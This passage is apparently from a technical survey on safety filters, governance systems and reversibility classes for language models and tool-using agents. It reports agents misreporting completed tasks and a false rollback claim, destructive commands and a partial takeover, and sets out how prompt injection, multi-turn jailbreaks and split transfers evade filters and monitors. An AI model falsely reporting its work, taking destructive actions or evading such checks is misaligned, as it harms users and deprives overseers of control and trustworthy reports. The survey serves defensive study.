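They tested the filter with Llama 3 8B on 50 sentence openings from Reddit. It added about 0.03 seconds per token at most settings. GPT-5-mini rated how positive the texts were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.24 without the filter and between 0.35 and 0.39 for γ from 0 to 0.8. These ratings are low given that the sentiment classifier had to accept the text at every token. At γ = 1 the average rose to 0.66, but one text ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun", which the classifier accepted even though it wasn't a sensible sentence.

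The filter also applies the classifier to unfinished sentences, although the classifier was trained on complete texts. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter would stop at "clumsy". In a second version, the filter checks three tokens at a time, which gives a sentence that starts badly some chance to become acceptable before the next check.

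### Filtering the next question in a conversation

A user can also lead a model towards a harmful answer through several harmless-looking questions. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) therefore treats the whole conversation as the system. A neural network compresses the questions and answers into a state xₖ and predicts how the next question will change it. The failure set contains the answers that a language-model judge scores as harmful.

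A safety predictor h(x, u) estimates the danger of asking question u in state x. Its sign is the reverse of the one used so far, so negative means safe. The barrier is

φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η,

where u ranges over the questions that could plausibly come next and η is a safety margin. Suppose three questions are possible, with predictions of −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1, and η is 0.2. Then φ is 0.1, and the state is unsafe because of the third question, whichever one the user has in mind. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if φ is negative at each turn and stays negative after the worst possible next question.

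This theorem has the form of a robust guarantee, with the user as the disturbance. Nobody can list every plausible question, so to train the barrier, Hu and colleagues assume that the questions in their recorded attacks are the worst ones. According to *TRACE* (2026), those recordings came from four multi-turn attack methods used on GPT-3.5-turbo. A new method that finds a worse question would violate this assumption.

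| Design | State | Failure set | Source of the labels | What the filter changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierSteer | Hidden state at layer 20 | States like those in harmful answers | A classifier's verdict on the whole answer | The hidden state |
| Miyaoka and Inoue | Text so far | Text that is not positive | A sentiment classifier | The next token |
| Hu and colleagues | Learned summary of the conversation | Harmful answers | Scores from a language-model judge | Which questions reach the model |

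### What the theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the inequality for the merged barrier. If the hidden state is in the learned safe set, the correction keeps it there. If the state is outside the set, the correction reduces the violation to at most e^(−α) times its previous size. Both results assume that one step of the real model closely follows the rule ḣ = u. With α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per token. Even if the rule held for many consecutive tokens, a violation could take 69 tokens to halve, and an agent can write a complete command in far fewer.

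The rule ḣ = u lets the controller move the hidden state in any direction and by any amount, so it can recover from every unsafe state, as in the benchmark systems with unlimited controls. No action is irreversible in this dynamics model, so the theorem gives no way to identify actions that are irreversible in the outside world.

Nobody has proved that the learned safe set is the right one either. The training penalties apply only at sampled states, and no verifier has checked the regions between them. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee and that later layers may turn an apparently safe hidden state into unsafe text. In an earlier abstract, they presented the method as a way of "enforcing safety guarantees", but in the ICML 2026 abstract they make the guarantees conditional on the barriers capturing the intended property.

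Proving that a function is a control barrier function does not show that it detects danger. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* shows that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, any function that meets mild assumptions is a control barrier function, even if only the first token can be controlled. A function that rewards a polite tone could therefore qualify as easily as one that detects danger.

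A safety margin can absorb small errors in a classifier, but maintaining it may take much more control effort. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), a filter that keeps a fixed distance from the boundary of toxic text needed 56 times as much control effort as an ordinary barrier filter. That experiment used a toy model with two tokens, so the ratio may be very different in a full-sized model. A margin also doesn't help when the classifier gives a high safety score to something dangerous.

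### From a safe hidden state to a safe tool call

Suppose an agent writes the command that deletes a database. In the backup model, this is safe only if the backup has at least four hours left. If the agent's text doesn't mention the backup, the hidden state is the same whether or not it has that long, so a barrier function of that state can't separate the safe case from the unsafe one. Even if the text mentions the backup, it may be wrong, as the Replit agent's claim about rollback was.

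The labels don't help either, because they come from a classifier that looks for harmful content in an answer, and an ordinary deletion command contains none. ReGuard's failure set, by contrast, consisted of outcomes such as collisions.

To bound the consequences of a tool call, a designer would have to add the state s of the outside system, a failure set of outcomes and a dynamics model Post(s, a), as in the database example. Let K be the resulting viability kernel. The hidden-state barrier would then need a proof of this statement:

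for every h with B(h) ≥ 0, every s in K that fits the text, and every command a that the model can produce from h, Post(s, a) ⊆ K.

This rules out deletion if the text doesn't make clear how long the backup will last. A proof would also have to follow the hidden state through every later layer and the random choice of each token until the command is complete. The neural barriers that passed a full check earlier had a few hundred neurons and at most four state variables.

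Checking the finished command is much easier. A filter outside the model can read the command, look up s and run the command only if Post(s, a) lies in K. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for physical machines, in which a barrier filter adjusts a language model's commands before they reach the motors. The state is that of the machine, so the guarantee does not depend on what the hidden states mean, but it still depends on the failure set, the dynamics model and an accurate reading of s.

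Placing BarrierSteer in front of such a filter could reduce interruptions, because the model would propose fewer dangerous commands. The filter's guarantee should still hold for any command the model might propose, since the adaptive attack succeeded against all four models.

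## A governance system for agents built on viability theory

A filter outside the model can check each finished command, but some dangers appear only over many commands. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply Aubin's viability theory to this problem. They treat a deployed agent as a system whose behaviour must stay within certain limits, and they forecast when the agent will cross those limits. Their Python library, RiskGate, implements the design.

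### Drift that no single request shows

An agent may have permission for everything it does and still become unsafe if its model is updated, its prompts change or an attacker learns which requests pass. Each request can still look normal. Marín and Chaudhary therefore argue that a governance system must keep statistics across requests and act on a trend before it reaches a limit. They also require that the system's interventions never loosen a limit.

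*LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for company agents, supports the claim that checking single requests is not enough. It pairs each of 100 risky tasks with a harmless version that ends in the same action, so checking only the final action cannot tell them apart. But the two versions differ in a fact about the situation, which behaviour statistics may also miss.

The evidence for how fast agents drift is weaker. Marín and Chaudhary claim that an agent without adaptive governance crosses a limit within hundreds of operations of its first change in behaviour. They cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) as observed data. In that paper, drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and cuts task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows, so these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

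The other cited source, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), describes real agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had e-mail accounts and could run system commands, sometimes trying to make them fail. The eleven documented cases include destructive commands and a partial system takeover. They show that such failures happen but don't establish a typical rate of drift.

### Behaviour as the state

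In Marín and Chaudhary's framework, the state consists mainly of statistics. It records how often each transaction outcome and tool call has occurred recently, how far these frequencies have moved from a reference, how block rates differ between customer groups, and the current limits. The distance between the recent frequencies p and the reference q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits:

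D(p‖q) = Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/q(k)).

Suppose an agent used to spend 70% of its tool calls on checking balances, 20% on transfers and 10% on account changes. Recently the shares have been 60%, 30% and 10%. These invented figures give

D = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.133 + 0.175 = 0.042 bits.

The framework sets the limit by drawing 5,000 random samples from the reference and choosing a value that few of them exceed. In the paper's examples, the limit is 0.085 bits.

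For each of the three constraints, the distance to the limit is d = (limit − reading)/limit. The distance is 1 when there is no sign of trouble, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The limits and weights below come from the paper, and the readings are invented.

| Constraint | What it measures | Limit | Reading | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Change in the agent's behaviour | 0.085 bits | 0.042 bits | 0.506 | 0.5 |
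| Fairness | Largest gap in block rate between one customer group and the rest | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Stability | Erratic changes in the algorithm that tunes the drift limits | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

The Viability Index is the weighted average of the distances, after any distance below −1 has been raised to −1:

VI = 0.5 × 0.506 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 ≈ 0.59.

Only the safety constraint measures the agent directly. The fairness constraint measures how the governance system's blocks affect customers, and the stability constraint measures the governance system's learning algorithm. Half of the index therefore measures how well the governance system is working.

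### Limits that can only tighten

To forecast a crossing, RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the slope is negative, the estimated time until the index reaches zero is

t* = −VI/slope.

If the index of 0.59 has been falling by 0.002 per operation, another invented figure, t* is 0.59/0.002 = 295 operations.

A component called the Autopilot intervenes when the index is below 0.3, t* is below a set minimum, or any constraint is broken. It can keep or lower each limit but never raise one. If the state is at the boundary and the relevant limit is already at its minimum, the Autopilot stops the agent.

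Marín and Chaudhary forbid loosening the limits because an attacker could exploit it. Doubling the drift limit to 0.17 bits would raise the safety distance in the table from 0.506 to 0.75, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. A person can later reverse an unnecessary block, but a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover.

Tightening the drift limit initially makes the agent look worse. Lowering the limit from 0.085 to 0.06 bits cuts the safety distance to 0.30 and the index to 0.49. Marín and Chaudhary expect the additional blocks to push the agent back towards its reference behaviour. If they don't, a low index can trigger more tightening until the Autopilot stops the agent.

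Some loosening is still possible, because a separate learning algorithm chooses among seven or eight preset drift limits. It earns 1.5 points for a correct block and 0.5 for a correct approval, and it loses 1 for a missed anomaly and 2 for a wrong block. Marín and Chaudhary call this scoring conservative, on the grounds that missed fraud costs far more than a wrong block. But if an operation has probability p of being an anomaly, blocking it scores better than allowing it only if

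1.5p − 2(1 − p) > −p + 0.5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 0.5. The scoring thus favours allowing a payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent, even if nobody could recover the money.

### Five transfers of $4,800

In one of the paper's worked examples, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. Transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval, so each one passes by itself, although they total $24,000. Splitting payments to stay below a reporting or approval threshold is called structuring.

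The index begins at 0.913 and barely changes. The agent has already performed 100 operations, including 20 transfers, so a few more hardly affect the frequencies. After the fourth transfer, the divergence is 0.00184 bits, about 2% of the limit.

A separate component, PlanGovernor, blocks the fifth transfer. It looks for suspicious sequences, such as steadily increasing payments or money that travels in a circle. Its structuring rule applies when three or more transfers to the same destination are each below the approval threshold but together reach it.

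Before the fifth transfer, $19,200 has left the account. The third transfer met all the conditions of the rule, since it brought the total to $14,400. But PlanGovernor also requires a risk score of at least 1.5 before it blocks, and the paper gives a score only for the fifth transfer (1.96).

A filter based on the payments could act earlier. Suppose the failure set contains every state in which one destination has received $5,000 or more within half an hour without a second approval. The state then needs to include only a running total for each destination. The filter blocks the second transfer because that transfer would raise the total to $9,600.

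### A forecast almost seven times too long

Marín and Chaudhary's other example is an agent that pre-approves loans. Over 500 applications, the block rate for a minority group rises steadily from 12% to 38% but stays at 12% for everyone else. The other two constraints hardly change.

At operation 300 the index is 0.760 and falling by 0.000624 per operation, which gives a forecast of more than 1,200 operations before it reaches zero. Without intervention, the agent would break the fairness limit after only 181 more. By operation 500 the gap in block rates would be 0.26, just past the limit of 0.25, and the index would still be 0.634.

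This happens because good values for two constraints can offset a bad value for the third. The fairness distance cannot count as less than −1, so with the other two at 0.96 and 0.83, the index stays above about 0.35 however unequal the block rates become, and the Autopilot triggers only at 0.3. If fairness and stability are perfect, even unlimited drift lowers the index only to zero.

Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the delay but call the forecast conservative because the index never reaches zero before the first constraint is broken. For safety, this error is in the wrong direction, because an agent that overestimates its distance from a constraint will act too late to avoid breaking it.

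Other parts of the system make up for this. RiskGate classifies the state by its worst constraint. In the example, the Autopilot intervenes at operation 300 because the gap in block rates has exceeded a separate target, while a standard significance test would not have raised an alarm until operation 408.

The safety value function avoids the problem by using the smallest margin instead of an average. A forecast from the fairness distance alone would be 0.376/0.00208, or 181 operations. This is exactly right because the example assumes a steady decline. Marín and Chaudhary suggest separate forecasts of this kind as an extension. *SiLR* (2026), a guard for language-model agents that control power grids, also keeps violations in different parts of the grid separate instead of combining them into one score.

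### A kernel that contains every stopped agent

Marín and Chaudhary prove that their system's viability kernel is never empty. They start with V, the set of states that satisfy all three constraints, and enlarge it to V† by adding every state in which the Autopilot has already stopped the agent. The Autopilot can always stop the agent, so it can keep the system in V† by doing so when the system reaches the edge of V.

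The same definition would wrongly classify the car in front of the wall as safe. Suppose a car counts as safe once its driver brakes fully. A car 30 m from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s then belongs to the kernel, because its driver can brake, and it still counts as safe when it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

The paper describes its theorem as deliberately weak. A stronger theorem would show that the agent can keep working within its limits without being stopped. That would require tightening to counteract drift faster than drift builds up, which the paper leaves as an assumption to test.

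The theorem is useful only if stopping is safe, but in the backup model, an agent that stops after deleting the database lets the backup expire. Inaction can also cause harm in any task with a deadline. If stopping were safe from every state outside the failure set, the viability kernel would contain all of those states. There would then be no states in which failure has not happened yet but cannot be avoided, and those are the states viability theory is meant to find.

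Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, make the same assumption explicitly. In their model, the action HALT hands control to a person and ends the task safely. They point out that a filter that permits only HALT always meets its safety target, and call it "safe and useless".

In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) therefore certify two properties separately for the software that runs an agent's commands: that the system can stay viable forever, and that it will finish the task within a fixed number of steps. A state belongs to their kernel only if the software has a safe response to every proposal the agent might make, whatever happens afterwards.

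They also prove that this kernel can shrink or even become empty if the state leaves out relevant history. Suppose an agent proposes to pay an invoice on the day it is due. The software must block the payment if the company has already paid, and allow it otherwise. If the state doesn't record earlier payments, no response is safe in both cases.

### What behaviour statistics leave out

Marín and Chaudhary's state describes the agent's behaviour and the governance system, not the databases and accounts that the agent changes. Suppose an agent's reference frequencies include one database deletion per 1,000 tool calls. If the latest 200 calls include one deletion and the other frequencies keep their proportions, the divergence is about 0.006 bits, less than a tenth of the limit, whether or not the deleted database had a backup.

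Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported a task as complete although the state of the system contradicted the report. A monitor that relied on those reports would have counted the tasks as successes.

RiskGate lets a company add rules that read the state of its business systems, and such a rule could block the deletion. But the company has to write that rule itself, because the framework doesn't compute which states of the outside world are recoverable.

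Baheri and Wei build their state from facts about the environment, such as whether the agent can write files or has already made an irreversible call. They use logs to estimate where each type of call leads from each state. The filter then limits the worst-case probability of harm during a task, for any agent whose actions it controls.

To allow for limited data, they consider every set of probabilities within a distance β of the logged frequencies. For n logged calls of one type from one state, with k possible next states, R such combinations of state and call type, and an accepted error probability of δ,

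β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Suppose 1,000 calls were all harmless, harm is the only other possible outcome, R is 50 and δ is 0.05. Then β is about 0.123, and up to half of it may represent harm that does not appear in the logs. The filter must therefore allow for a 6.2% risk per call, and lowering this to 1% would take about 38,000 harmless calls. An engineer can rule out harm in advance for a given type of call, but the guarantee fails if that judgement is wrong.

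Baheri and Wei recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 test episodes with seven controllers, six of them built on open models. Marín and Chaudhary report no comparable measurements. Their two examples apply the equations to assumed numbers, and they leave detection rates, false alarms and comparisons with other systems to later work. No such evaluation appears to have been published since.

They do compare their design on paper with the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*. They rate its coverage as high for two cases (resource exhaustion and denial of service), partial for eight, and low for one, in which agents influenced each other. The rating for that case is low because RiskGate monitors each agent separately.

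## Reversibility classes for the tools that agents call

Marín and Chaudhary's statistics count a database deletion as one tool call, whether or not anyone can undo it. A label on the tool could indicate before a call whether its effects can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) defines five such labels, called reversibility classes. The preprint comes with labels for 536 tools and a program that looks up the class of each proposed call.

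### Five classes

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
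| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

A call gets the class of its worst effect, and unknown tools count as R4. The class can depend on the arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. For example, a file-editing tool is R0 if the agent asks only for a preview. Rules that lower a class have to describe a narrow, safe form of the call, because a call can be dangerous without containing an obviously dangerous word. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, may still call a function that changes something.

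The classes describe what happens when a call works as requested, so they leave out malfunctions such as the failed folder command that led Gemini CLI to destroy files.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

R1 is the only class that lets an agent change something before anyone has agreed to it. It has three requirements:

- a version history or a copy made before the call contains the complete earlier state;
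- the agent, or the person it acts for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

At PocketOS, Railway's disaster backups met the first requirement but not the second, because only Railway's staff could restore them. Deleting the volume was therefore R3 at best.

Disclosure breaks the third requirement. Deleting a public message removes the stored copy, but people who have read it still know what it said. In the dynamics model, their knowledge is part of the state, and none of the agent's actions can restore its earlier value. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. They don't count notifications that a tool sends as a by-product, and they acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about which messages are by-products.

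An operator can lower some other calls to R1 by first saving a copy of the earlier state. The original class applies unless the program receives confirmation that the copy exists. But copying a file does not justify lowering the class of a payment or a disclosure.

### A registry of 536 tools

The registry covers 20 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rating 148 and leaving two undecided.

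| Registry class | Tools | Share of registry | Tools rated in review | Same class in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Only 75 of the 148 ratings (51%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Even this agreement isn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI proposed them.

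The sample understates the overall match because it included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting the results by the registry's composition raises the match to about 74%. But errors matter most in R1, where the review changed 30 of 31 labels, all to a higher class. If the review is right, almost every tool that agents can now use to make changes without approval should require it. The reviewer's labels and the registry's often reflected different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

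MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. All 13 comparable R2 tools differed because no combination of hints translates into R2. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent had to ask for approval. The comparison cannot show which class was right, because the registry's labels are drafts and the hints are unverified.

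The lookup program returned the expected class in all 738 rule checks. The expected classes came from the same rules that the program uses, so the checks show only that it follows those rules.

### Eleven attacks and one modelling choice

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, to see how often the classes would interrupt an agent. They counted the calls for which each rule would have required approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data that agents read, and τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers.

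The attacker succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. The other 1,209 runs contained no attack.

| Rule | Attack actions held for approval | Requests in runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
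| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The session guard records whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has, the guard classifies every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. That list was empty in the replay.

The eleven extra attacks all come from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and catching them depends on treating a web visit as a possible disclosure. Opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, so an agent that has seen a password can reveal it by opening an attacker's page with the password in the address. If web visits count as ordinary reads, as they do under the read/write rule, the score falls back to 18. A read/write rule that counted web visits as writes would presumably have caught the same eleven.

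The precaution added only nine requests overall, but the effect was uneven. Requests rose from 34 to 47 in the 21 attack-free Slack runs and fell from 28 to 24 in the office runs.

The larger problem is that both rules require human approval too often. In the runs without attacks, the session guard would have interrupted more than one call in five, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request for approval. Saving files in advance removed one of the 1,904 requests. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused a dangerous request, or what the agent would have tried next.

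*SABER* (2025) provides separate evidence for concentrating approvals on state-changing calls. It compares agents' runs with reference solutions. For Claude 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 96% (enough to turn an even chance into about 4%), while each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. State-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so requiring approval for each one would interrupt about one step in six. These results support the read/write rule but don't test whether finer classes would do better.

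### Restores that erase a colleague's later work

An undo procedure can do damage even when it restores everything to its earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes let a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge the versions |
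|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | restores the original | restores the original | restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | erases the colleague's work | stops and keeps the file | removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | erases the colleague's work | stops and keeps the file | stops and keeps the file |

They found the same problem in Git, which stores a project's history as a chain of saved versions called commits. The registry lists the commit tool under R1 because a standard command moves the branch back one commit. This works if nothing else has happened, but if a colleague has since made another commit, the command removes that commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. If the agent's commit completed a merge, the command restores the files but not the markers of the merge in progress.

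In a database test, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the colleague's row. A safer procedure checked for later changes and stopped when it found any, leaving the table for someone to deal with.

Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening a tab restored text in an ordinary field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text in a rich editor. A single reversibility class for "close tab" can't cover all these cases.

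### An undo procedure as a fallback policy

In viability theory, a declared undo procedure is a fallback policy, and the states in which it works form a backup set. For the Git command, that set excludes states in which a merge was in progress or a colleague has added a commit. An unconditional R1 label is correct only if the backup set contains every state in which an agent might make the call, and the Git tests show that it doesn't. A more accurate label would state the condition under which the undo procedure works, and a filter would check that condition in the repository, since it can't be determined from the call's arguments.

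A state outside this backup set may still be recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi note, for example, that their test doesn't rule out another way of restoring the lost merge markers.

The classes are based on the everyday sense of "irreversible", so even a harmless e-mail to a customer falls in R4. They can also miss an action that makes failure unavoidable. In the backup model, suppose that the database is lost, the backup expires in three hours and a restore takes three hours. If the agent spends the next hour reading log files, it makes only R0 calls, but it no longer has time to restore the database.

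*NaSh* (2025), a design for a program that turns plain-language instructions into computer commands, proposes that each service return an "undo context" stating how long an undo remains possible. A service that calls others would pass on the earliest deadline. This would supply the value of n in the backup model, a value PocketOS did not have.

A deadline for undoing a change is of little use without knowing how long the undo takes. Suppose two changes each take 40 minutes to undo and both must be undone within an hour. The agent can undo either one in time, but if it has to undo them one after the other, it finishes 20 minutes late. A filter would also have to check that a later call doesn't destroy the means of undoing an earlier one, as deleting the backup did in the database model.

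### Tools that prepare their own undo

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of later work when several agents change the same live system. Before a tool changes anything, it registers an inverse, such as restoring the configuration it is about to replace. Database researchers have used this kind of compensation, called a saga, since the 1980s.

In one example, an agent repairs services that run a faulty version of a program. Another agent copies one of these services before the repair, and the copy keeps the fault. Both agents report success. Undoing all of either agent's work would waste most of it.

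CoAgent starts by setting the order in which the agents' work should take effect. If changes arrive out of order, it undoes them with the registered inverses and reapplies them in the right order. It also notifies an agent when something the agent has read changes. The agent then judges whether its plan still holds and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.

On ten tasks with conflicts, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, 13% of trials passed. Conventional locks, which make agents wait for each other, gained almost no speed. But the guarantee depends on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials DeepSeek v4 flash misjudged whether a notification mattered. A registered inverse doesn't help if the change has already reached an outsider.

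### POLAR: finding a way back before the call

A class records somebody's earlier judgement about a tool. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead search for a recovery sequence each time an agent proposes a change. A person first writes down how each tool's effects relate to the other tools. POLAR then works backwards through the proposed calls, looks for a way to undo each one and gives it a score:

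- an exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry;
- an effect that is undoable under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and zero otherwise;
- a partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee;
- an effect that uses up something irreplaceable or reaches the outside world scores zero.

A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the calls if that score is below 0.80. Suppose one step has a condition that holds and a w of 0.99, and another is a partial remedy with a w of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05. The steps score 0.99 and 0.855, so the sequence scores 0.855 and POLAR allows the calls. If the loss were 0.15, the remedy would score 0.765 and POLAR would block the calls.

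Taking the minimum fixes the flaw in RiskGate's weighted average, because a good step can't make up for a bad one. But the minimum ignores the length of the sequence. If the scores were probabilities, three independent steps at 0.85 would all succeed only 61% of the time. POLAR neither carries out the recovery nor simulates the full state after the call, so it never tests whether the sequence works.

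Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench. The table gives the average task reward, from 0 to 1, without POLAR and then with it.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
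| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

The average rose in eight of the 18 cases. The four weaker models improved on airline tasks, but the search for a recovery sequence may not be why. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so it refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so it can score better by making fewer.

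In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which a customer may legitimately want. It also scores a handover to a human agent as zero, because the handover counts as an external effect. Baheri and Wei use that same action as their safe fallback. None of these results measures prevented harm, because nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

### Classifying actions by their algebra

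Undo also matters when an agent has done exactly what the user asked and the user then has a change of mind. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify actions for this case by what happens when one action follows another:

- an idempotent action (I) leaves the outside world unchanged, however often the agent repeats it;
- a reversible action (R) has an inverse a⁻¹, so that doing a and then a⁻¹ has no net effect;
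- a compensable action (K) has no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable;
- an irreversible action (X) has no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

The name of the first class is misleading. Overwriting a file with fixed text is also idempotent in the ordinary sense, because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but it destroys the old contents. CoAgent has to save them before such a write.

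The two schemes also disagree about e-mail. Zhai and colleagues call a sent e-mail compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 if it goes to outsiders. The right class depends on the failure set, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a password.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from their definitions that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its past actions are. If a K action conflicts with the new request, the agent cannot avoid the cost of compensating for it. If an X action conflicts with the request, no planner can fully satisfy the request. The practical advice is to postpone such actions or build tools that can undo them.

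They also propose a warning sign, the share ρ of available tools that are in class I or R. They claim that a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because ρ counts tools, not calls. An agent with one search tool and three payment tools has a ρ of 0.25, but it may search 20 times and pay once.

The algorithm finds the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new request, undoes the work from that action onward and makes a new plan. The tests used simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

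| Response to the new request | Quality, DeepSeek-V3 | Steps discarded | Quality, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| Restart from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 | 2.48 | 13.57 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Ignore the request | 1.99 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |

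The algorithm did about as well as a full restart with DeepSeek-V3 while discarding far less work, but it did no better than ignoring the request with Claude Haiku 4.5. Preserving earlier work has little value if the agent can't continue sensibly from it. The tools were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether undo procedures work in real services.

### Learned resets and relative reachability

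Waghmare and Sufi trace the idea of judging actions by recoverability to reinforcement learning. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and co-authors trained one policy to do a task and another to return to the starting state. The reset policy's value function estimates whether the return will succeed, and the system stops an attempt when that estimate gets too low. The system thus learns a backup set from experience, whereas people have to declare one in the registry.

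Krakovna and co-authors, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (revised 2019), gave the agent a penalty for making states harder to reach. If R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, the penalty in the current state x is the average over all states s of

max(0, R(b; s) − R(x; s)),

where b is a baseline state for comparison. An agent that breaks a vase pays a penalty because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

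The objection is that such an agent may prevent changes it should allow. Suppose b is the state at the start of the task, and a colleague is about to permanently delete an old draft. Once the draft is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The agent then incurs the penalty even though it did nothing, so it has a reason to stop the colleague.

Krakovna and co-authors address this by choosing b differently. They compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The colleague's deletion then appears on both sides of the comparison, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. Comparing at each step also avoids rewarding an agent for undoing its own useful work to match a world in which it never acted.

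The file tests depend on the same choice of baseline. Restoring the saved file uses the starting state as the baseline, so it erases the colleague's edit. A merge is meant to produce the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it. Reversibility classes don't create an incentive to interfere with other people, because they apply only to the agent's own calls.

### What Singapore's guidance asks for

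Official guidance has begun to treat irreversible actions as a separate concern. Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's government press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Version 1.5 of the framework followed in May.

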